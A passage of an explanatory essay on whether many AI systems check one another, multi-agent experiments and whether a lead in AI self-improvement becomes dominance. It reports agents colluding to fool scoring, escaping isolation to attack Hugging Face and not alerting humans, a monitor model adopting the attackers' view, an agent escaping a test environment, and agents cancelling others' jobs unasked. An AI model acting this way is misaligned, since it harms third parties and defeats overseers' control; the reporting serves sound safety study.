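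Like Altman's 2015 argument for many AIs, the analogy assumes that the members of this society are roughly equal in strength. It also assumes that they are independent. People differ in upbringing, interests and loyalties, so they rarely all make the same mistake or want the same thing, and when they disagree, none can rewrite the others' opinions. A trillion AIs might share these features or have none of them, depending on who builds and runs them.

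How far each system exceeds human intelligence matters as much as how many systems there are. Altman told Collison that developers could confine a powerful model to a sealed test environment up to a point, and could get further by monitoring its actions and even its internal activity. But eventually they would need real confidence that it wanted people to stay in control. He called an intelligence a million times greater than ours "strange".

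A month later he and Brockman turned this into a proposal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they asked AI laboratories to agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman gave his reason on the a16z podcast of 6 December: "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control" (quoted by Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near*).

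The proposal would limit how clever each AI is, but not how many there are. Perplexity measures a single model, so it stays the same whether a company runs ten copies or ten billion. A trillion agents would be about 125 for every person alive. Even if each did only as much as one human worker, together they would do over a hundred times as much as humanity, and an organised group can do things that none of its members could do alone. People might well understand every individual agent and still not understand what they were all doing together. Under such a limit, the advantage would go to whoever could afford to run the most agents.

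### Four meanings of "many"

When OpenAI's leaders talk about many AIs, they may mean many running copies, many different models, many developers or many people in control. Each of these can exist without the others.

| What there are many of | Where it appears in 2026 | What one party could still control |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | "A trillion AIs" (October) | The model behind them, its rules and its hardware |
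| Different models | AIs that check and compete with each other (October) | All the models, if one company owns them |
| Developers | Several leading companies side by side (December) | Little alone, but a handful could control a great deal together |
| People in control | Power held "in a decentralized way by people" (April) | Very little, if people can overrule the developers |

If a trillion agents were all copies of one OpenAI model, they would still often disagree, because they would work for different people. A tenant's agent would argue for a lower rent and the landlord's agent for a higher one. Across billions of such disputes, the agents would look very much like Altman's society.

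The resemblance ends when the disagreement is with OpenAI. The company publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and updated it on the day the interview with Collison came out. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what the developers allow. The tenant and the landlord can each tell their agent what to argue for, but only OpenAI can move an outer boundary, and one new version of the model would change the behaviour of both agents and all the others. OpenAI could also raise the price, refuse to serve a country, or keep the fastest agents for its own research.

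OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, among them human agency and faithfulness to human intent. These might provide some protection, since copies that really cared about human agency might refuse to help an executive seize power, much as soldiers sometimes refuse an order. But OpenAI chooses the values and could train the next version differently, and, as Parekh noted, it acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The order of authority does not seem to have been a response to Altman's new enthusiasm for many AIs. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

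Copies also share their faults. If an agent misses a certain kind of error in one case out of 100, and an independent agent with the same failure rate checks its work, both will miss the error in only one case out of 10,000. If the checker is a copy that misses exactly the same cases, the rate stays at one in 100. Real copies would fall in between, since they would have different instructions and information. Using many different models would reduce this problem, but control would still be concentrated if one company owned them all.

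If the trillion copies were of an open-weight model, which people download and run on their own machines, they would still share the same faults, but nobody could change them all or switch them off. That would solve the problem of central control but make a dangerous model impossible to recall. On the a16z podcast in December, a host asked Altman how far open source could balance the power of the big laboratories. He said it was part of the answer but that access to computing and models mattered more, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation. This makes sense, because a person who has the model but only a laptop could run very few of the trillion agents.

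Altman also said that avoiding concentrated power would probably mean having several leading companies, and that no single entity should make all the decisions. With several developers, a customer who dislikes one company's boundaries can go to another, and if one company turns its agents against the public, the others have agents to resist with. Several competing companies are therefore much closer to Madison's separate institutions than a trillion copies are. But everyone else would still depend on a few firms. Those firms may find it convenient to agree with each other, and OpenAI's shared limits would require them to.

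A personal AGI for everyone would give people more power over their own affairs, but no vote on what the developer does next. AI may also weaken an old protection against rulers, who have always needed large numbers of clerks, soldiers and engineers to cooperate. If agents can do that work, a small group would need far fewer people to go along with it. AI could therefore become more widely used while control over it becomes more concentrated. OpenAI has said much more about how it will spread the use of AI than about how it will spread control. On control, Altman has mostly pointed to democratic processes without describing how they would bind his own company.

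### Racing against a single winner

OpenAI opposes a single winner but is working hard to stay ahead. In September Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moved, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported. At the staff meeting a month later, he said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. An agency or a merger would require large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and he did not want OpenAI to fall behind while waiting for it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders are unlikely to welcome a slower pace.

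Part of OpenAI's answer is that competition is a safeguard. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post that proposed the shared limits, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If OpenAI dropped out, fewer companies would remain and the leader might be further ahead. Altman has also described the race as one in which several companies can do well. In a summer interview reported in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said he had always assumed that others would make good, cheap models, and that OpenAI only needed to win on its own ground. He expected modest profits on trillions of dollars of revenue to pay for training. That ambition is more ordinary than capturing the light cone, though the revenue would still far exceed the annual sales of today's largest companies.

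Altman and Brockman also argued that everyone should slow down together, because without shared rules the cautious laboratories would be left behind. They pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

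A company can consistently support a limit for everyone while refusing to slow down alone. Governments have negotiated arms treaties while building weapons, and some of those treaties worked. But every laboratory can take the same position, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The value of OpenAI's position therefore depends on its efforts to get the limit agreed, and the November proposal left difficult questions unanswered. As Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The September pause counts for more because OpenAI accepted the drawbacks of pausing without waiting for anyone else, although it was responding to a failure of its own.

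Competition also works as a safeguard only while the race stays close. In June, Altman and Pachocki expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and thought that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress. The company in the third endgame wins by getting there first. Altman and Pachocki's reason for going ahead anyway was that aligning AI is a hard research problem and their researchers would need AI's help with it. But a system that speeds up alignment research can speed up other research too, and OpenAI would be relying on its own restraint to keep the two separate.

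By December Altman sounded less comfortable with this. One of the a16z hosts asked him about a new proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to let the public use a model before its developer used it for automated research. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but said he did not have great confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. He shared Amodei's aim but was unsure of the method. He thought there would have to be limits on how fast and how far self-improvement went, and that these mattered more. Amodei's idea would address the concentration of power more directly, since it would stop a laboratory from improving its AI with a model that nobody else had. A limit on capability would still allow this until the AI reached the limit.

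The Charter had committed OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, whatever other companies did. This was one way to compete while accepting that a rival might build AGI first. In the April principles that replaced this commitment, Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger such a period, or that OpenAI would stop if the others declined to join.

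## Whether many AI systems keep one another in check

In 2015 Altman expected "many, many AIs" to hold back the few people who meant harm, and in October 2026 he still preferred a trillion slightly superhuman AIs to a single vast one. For most of the years between, the idea was hard to test because few AI systems could work alone long enough to restrain one another. By the end of 2026 researchers had studied large groups of agents, both in experiments and in one serious incident.

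### The case for many

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026), published in July 2026, the computer scientist and science fiction author Ramez Naam contrasted a "singleton" world with a "plural" one. Naam was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved to the United States at three. In the singleton world, safety depends on getting one extremely powerful AI right, and on the most trustworthy people building it first. In the plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, so others can counter most of what any person, company or government could do.

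Naam expects accidents and misuse in a world with many AI systems, as there were with the printing press and the internet. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to concentrate AI, because more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues in engineering terms that an organisation with sole control of AGI would be a single point of failure, because one accident there could be catastrophic and every attacker would know what to target. It adds that such an organisation might lock in its own values for everyone, and that the contest to run it would favour ruthless people.

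In an interview that November, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) emphasised defence, because wide access to AI lets the people who run websites and other systems find and fix weaknesses in them. He thought several competing companies with closed models were already much less risky than one laboratory, and that open-weight models reduced the risk of monopoly further. He also wanted developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

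The argument about defenders depends on timing, because they have to install a fix on every machine before an attacker finds one without it. Developers can give defenders a head start, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, but then fewer people have access, at least for a while. The technology also may not spread as Naam hopes. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the mainframes of the 1960s, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

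### Each AI as another chance of disaster

In January 2023, Altman said that several AGIs were better than one. A reader disagreed, arguing that if each AGI has some chance of ending humanity, through malice or carelessness, then every additional one increases the danger, and with enough of them disaster is almost certain. Rod Deyo made a similar point in a comment on Naam's July essay, asking readers to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

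If each AI has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that none of *n* AIs does is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. For illustration, suppose *p* is 1 percent. That chance is then 9.6 percent with ten AIs, just over 50 percent with 69, and 63 percent with a hundred.

This calculation assumes that the AIs fail independently, that a single failure is enough for disaster, and that nobody steps in to stop it. The answer changes a great deal without those assumptions:

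| If each AI has a 1% chance of failing | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, and nobody intervenes | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| The other AIs stop nine failures in ten | 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| The other AIs stop 99 failures in 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| All share one flaw and fail together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Ten AIs are as safe as one only if the other AIs stop nine in every ten failures, and with a hundred AIs that rises to about 99 in every 100. A larger group might reach the higher rate because it has more AIs to stop each failure, but only if they notice the failure and act.

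The last row is less reassuring than it looks. A shared flaw keeps the risk at 1 percent however many AIs there are, but if that flaw causes a failure, no working AI is left to help. This matters most where one rogue system can't do much alone. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, and disaster happens only if a majority fail at once. The chance of disaster is about one in five billion if they fail independently, but still 1 percent if they are copies that always fail together.

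Naam and his critics disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how much damage one AI could do before anyone stopped it. When the interviewer asked what would change his mind, Naam said he would change it if he believed that one AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". If one model could do that, a single failure would be enough, and the first row of the table would be roughly right unless the other AIs were excellent at policing it. If it couldn't, the other AIs would have time to respond, and having many of them would be an advantage.

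The forum post *Resilience via fragmented power* argues that a world of dispersed AI would also need something like a police force or an immune system. The simplest version is a very powerful AI whose only job is to prevent others from accumulating power. This works only if people can align that AI and the first developer to build one is willing to give it this job. It would also bring back much of the concentration of power that dispersal was meant to avoid, which may be why the post then considers police that are not a single all-powerful system.

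### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

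Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They began working together to trick the automatic scoring into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

The agents often recognised that this was out of bounds. One acknowledged this in its reasoning and then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another that avoided the most destructive actions but carried on with the rest. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised the matter with the other agents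 instead.

At least once, one agent did restrain another. An agent asked the group whether it could email an outsider to request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the group was already breaking into another company's computers. The attack faded after many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

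By the same formula, if each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the probability that all of them would stay silent, as they did, was about six in a million. Either each agent was far less likely than that to speak up, or their choices were closely linked. In both cases, having 1,200 potential witnesses provided almost no protection.

There are good reasons not to generalise too far from this. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. Most of the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in some situations. METR also studied only agents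 that had used the message board, so the 90 percent figure covers only agents already in contact, and not the tens of thousands that never were. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their failure therefore looks more like conformity with other agents than a deliberate effort to act against humans.

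Even so, the incident weakens one of Naam's arguments. By the time he published his July essay, less than two weeks after the attack, fear of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes no longer rested only on thought experiments. The attack was still far from an extinction risk, and he had asked for evidence of one.

### Nine copies and nobody responsible

The agents in the July incident were trying to cheat, whereas *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents cooperating on legitimate work. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They repeated most versions of the experiment about 30 times with each of five models.

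In one task the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so reaching 95 percent meant catching at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how many sepsis cases the program would miss.

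Teams usually made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two weaker models. More capable models don't always make worse teams, however. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

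Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people being less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each assumes someone else will. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task. The connection was much weaker in the news task.

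A group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, worked well when teams wrote consulting proposals.

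This result is partly encouraging for anyone who wants copies of a model to check one another. All nine agents were the same model, and one could still protect patients once it had the duty and authority to do so, so their similarity was not the main obstacle here. But the successful arrangement gave one agent power over the others, which makes it closer to the international safety agency that Altman favours than to a society of equals that regulates itself.

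The study also treats the single agent as the standard, although a team that missed more sepsis cases was cheaper, as instructed. Few people would accept that trade for a fatal illness, but in other tasks it could be harder to say whether the team or the single agent had chosen better.

### One agent for each person

Altman wants everyone to have a personal AGI. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a small version of this, in which each user had their own agent and all the agents had to share something. It compared this arrangement with a single coordinator agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models.

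In one set of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. As the number of Sonnet 5 agents rose from four to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

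Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times in each run, while those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so judging such groups by their total output can mislead. In another set of scenarios, people ordered food or booked trips together, and one of them made a particular request, sometimes for medical reasons. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

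These results concern efficiency more than safety from domination. The coordinator did well because it saw everyone's requests and could decide alone, but those advantages would also make it dangerous if its owner turned it against its users. Naam could reasonably say the lost efficiency is worth accepting, since he expects a world with many AI systems to be messy.

The performance lost by working without a leader may also be avoidable. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook whoever they displaced. Three extra instructions, including one not to put urgent patients off with a waiting list, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent under a coordinator. In a scenario about finishing software repairs before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, once they all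 knew the order of priority. Good shared rules can apparently replace much of what a central authority does. In each case, though, the researchers wrote the rules for that setting, and different settings needed different rules. Agents that meet outside simulations may have no such rules and nobody with the authority to impose them.

### Copies are not rivals

Nearly all this evidence concerns copies of one model. Srinivasan and colleagues built each team from a single Claude model. Paliskara and colleagues compared GPT, Qwen and Claude but reported results for each model separately, which shows how each behaves in such a group but not how they would restrain one another. The July attack involved two models, but one company made both. None of these results tests the situation most important to Altman's and Naam's argument, in which competing companies' AIs watch each other and have good reason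 to report what they see.

Copies of a model can at least be made to act less alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups running on OpenAI's Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. Google's Gemini improved from 5.50 to 7.25, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever number it saw. A trivial difference can therefore be enough to stop some copies from all choosing the same thing, though it would presumably take much more to give them different values or blind spots.

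METR's investigation offers some support for using a rival's AI as the inspector. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out.

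An AI from another company might be less inclined to sympathise with the model it checks, and its maker would profit from exposing a competitor's faults. But the leading companies train their models with similar methods and on much of the same public text, so the models may share some of those faults. Researchers could measure how independent the models are by checking whether those from different developers miss the same problems.

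### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if rival AIs kept one another from ever seizing power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

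If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for human work, companies and states will depend less on people. Workers lose income, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in decisions. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources.

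This could happen without any AI planning it, even if each did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Altman's 2021 proposal to pay every adult a share of company and land values would help with the lost income, but it would not replace the bargaining power people have because others need their work.

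Competition makes this problem worse, even though it is supposed to protect people in a world with many AGIs. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that hands decisions over to AI, and the pressure to give up supervision grows with the number of rivals. A single developer could slow down without losing its market, although nothing would force it to.

This argument about incentives has no experimental support, and it depends on AI continuing to improve throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. That assumption is open to doubt, because an economy whose customers were losing their incomes, or a state losing its citizens' support, might struggle to pay for the next generation of data centres. People could also still vote during much of the process.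 Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the pressures reinforce one another, so voters might not act together until their votes counted for little.

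## Whether a lead in AI grows into dominance

Rival AI systems can restrain one another only while their developers stay roughly level. In 2017 Sutskever thought one overnight experiment might produce AGI. Today the main reason to expect one laboratory to pull far ahead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Altman's third endgame, in which a single company shuts down its rivals, begins with recursive self-improvement.

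### How self-improvement could make a lead decisive

The process is a loop:

1. A laboratory trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work.
2. Many copies of the model write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so the laboratory finds improvements sooner.
3. The laboratory uses those improvements to train a better model.
4. The better model does more of the work, and the next round takes less time.

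Parts of the self-improvement loop already exist. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Even so, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had yet achieved full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

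In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of where the loop could lead. He called a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it brought enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. He described the speed of AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once AI supplies most of that effort, each gain in ability adds to the effort, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

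Bostrom thought that whether a lead grew into dominance depended largely on how long takeoff lasted. Leads in technology usually amount to months or a few years. If takeoff took hours or days, the leading project would probably finish before its nearest rival had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible.

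Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave an influential reply in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, somebody will build one that is good at it. Companies will use that weaker AI wherever it is profitable, so the superb one will arrive in a world that already has many nearly as strong. Christiano thought world output would probably double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Growth would be extremely fast, but the leader would still have close competitors.

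His argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump from nowhere. It's less reassuring about a laboratory that is slightly ahead when growth speeds up, because its lead can grow enormously even if no laboratory's progress jumps.

### Two laboratories three months apart

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, times as capable as the follower, even though the absolute gap between them keeps growing.

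Under this kind of growth, the speed of improvement is proportional to capability. Now suppose it is proportional to the square of capability, so that an AI twice as capable improves four times as fast. If *x* is capability and *t* is time in years, then d*x*/d*t* = *x*². The solution is *x* = 1/(*T*−*t*), where *T* is the time at which the leader's capability would become infinite. The follower's curve has the same shape but reaches infinity three months later, so the leader is 1 + 0.25/(*T*−*t*) times as capable as the follower.

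| Time before *T* | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Three months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One month | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| One week | 52 | 3.7 | 14 |

The leader's only advantage is that it started three months earlier; its ideas are no better than the follower's, and it works no harder. That head start makes little difference a year before *T* but an enormous one in the last week.

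Growth can also be slower than exponential, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If capability grows with the square of the time since a laboratory started, the leader is 1.78 times as capable as its rival after one year but only 1.05 times as capable after ten. The same head start can therefore produce a lead that grows, holds steady or shrinks, depending on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress.

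No laboratory could follow the steepest curve to *T*, where it becomes infinite. The laboratory would run short of chips or electricity first, and some experiments take weeks of computing however well an AI designs them. People also have to check the results. On 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A laboratory that tested thousands of AI-generated ideas for training its next model would also have to check the results, often without a proof checker.

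Suppose such limits stop both laboratories at a capability of 12, which the leader reaches one month before *T*. The leader is then four times as capable as the follower, but the follower catches up three months later. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses those three months to do something lasting, such as disabling the follower's computers or buying up the chips the follower needs. If hardware sets the limit, the laboratory with more chips could also stay ahead even if both knew the same things.

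Copying narrows the gap as well. If the follower needs one month to learn everything the leader knows, the lead is effectively one month instead of three. With steady doubling, this lowers the ratio from 1.68 to 1.19. On the steeper curve, it lowers the ratio one week before *T* from 14 to 5.3, which is still a large advantage. To hold the ratio steady on that curve, the follower would have to copy faster and faster as *T* approached.

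### How rivals catch up, and how a leader can stop them

Ideas spread quickly between AI companies. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024. By the end of March 2025 Google had a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Models also pick up published ideas from their training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had both memorised details of the same recent paper on training methods.

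Researchers carry unpublished knowledge when they change jobs. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. A company can also learn from a rival's product by distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers to many questions and training a cheaper model to imitate them. The company gains much of the skill without having to discover how to produce it.

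Similar access to chips also keeps companies close, since Nvidia and the big cloud companies want to sell to several laboratories. But a laboratory that wants far more computing has to order it well in advance. Altman recalled in July 2026 that when OpenAI first asked for huge amounts, almost every supplier thought it was crazy. Microsoft was the first to agree, and Oracle later became a major partner, 龙 reported. Altman said OpenAI still ordered too little. A follower that learns the leader's methods may therefore have to wait a long time for the hardware to use them.

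A leader can also slow the spread of its ideas by keeping them secret. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to remove confidential material from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to take out information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believed it knew useful things that its rivals did not.

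Distillation and imitation also depend on access to the leader's model. If a laboratory sells access to its best model, competitors can question it, study its strengths and train on its answers; otherwise they have to rely on leaks, departing staff and guesswork. In the example, that access is the difference between a one-month lead and a three-month lead, which matters more when growth is faster.

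### How close the leaders were

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-month lead is worth about 3.5 points. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's o1 by about 2 points. Sixteen days later OpenAI's o3 took it back by 2.4 points, or about nine weeks of progress. The margins of error overlapped, so either model might have been better.

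By late 2026 the gaps between AI companies had widened, at least among those just behind the leaders. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its own index and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44. Meta's score does not cover its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Epoch AI's index uses a different scale, so its figure of 14 points a year doesn't show how many months this gap represents. The gap suggests that a company can spend heavily on AI and still trail the leader by a wide margin.

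The best open-weight models were Chinese, and some months behind the best public ones. Altman said in a July interview that Chinese open-source models were "getting very good" (CNBC, 2026). These models give everyone access to at least their level of capability. For many jobs, once an open-weight model is good enough, a better one from a leading laboratory adds little. That access is less useful in a contest between AIs, such as one between an attacker and a defender, where a model has to be better than its opponent.

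Evidence about the leading laboratories' internal models is harder to find, but an episode in October 2026 provides some. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. This central conjecture of computer science concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's method ten days earlier.

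The episode fits a race between two close leaders better than a decisive lead by one, because a laboratory years behind could hardly have produced the same result in the same month. The release dates do not show who was first, though, since OpenAI's model may also have found its proof some time before publication. A single problem is a small sample, and both companies may have chosen it because of the same recent advances.

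### The models that stayed inside

A month later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models.

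The sources were anonymous, but public evidence supports part of what they said. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and most of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face were also unreleased. In August, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for coding, agents and generating data but had no plans to release. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

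Public rankings understate how far the two leading laboratories are ahead of everyone else, because both have stronger models they have not released. For the same reason, the rankings are a poor guide to how far one of the two is ahead of the other. A customer comparing Anthropic's best public model with a good open-weight one might conclude that the gap was closing, even while the gap that matters for research, which includes unreleased models, was growing.

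Mills also described an idea that would make this permanent. Some people think that, for safety, the top companies should keep their most capable AI internal and give outsiders some of its benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. A few companies would then decide which uses of their strongest AI to allow and would keep the rest for themselves. But Anthropic's own spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

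However, a laboratory that holds a model back can lose its lead. It gives up revenue and whatever it would have learned from customers, while competitors may release something nearly as good. If it also stops using the model internally, it loses the faster research the model made possible. If the leader in the example paused all its work for three months while the follower carried on, the follower would catch up. A leader that keeps its work secret without pausing extends its lead, because it keeps improving and gives its rivals less to copy.

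### How much of the research AI was doing

On 18 November, OpenAI published its most detailed figures on how much its agents were speeding up its own work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users.

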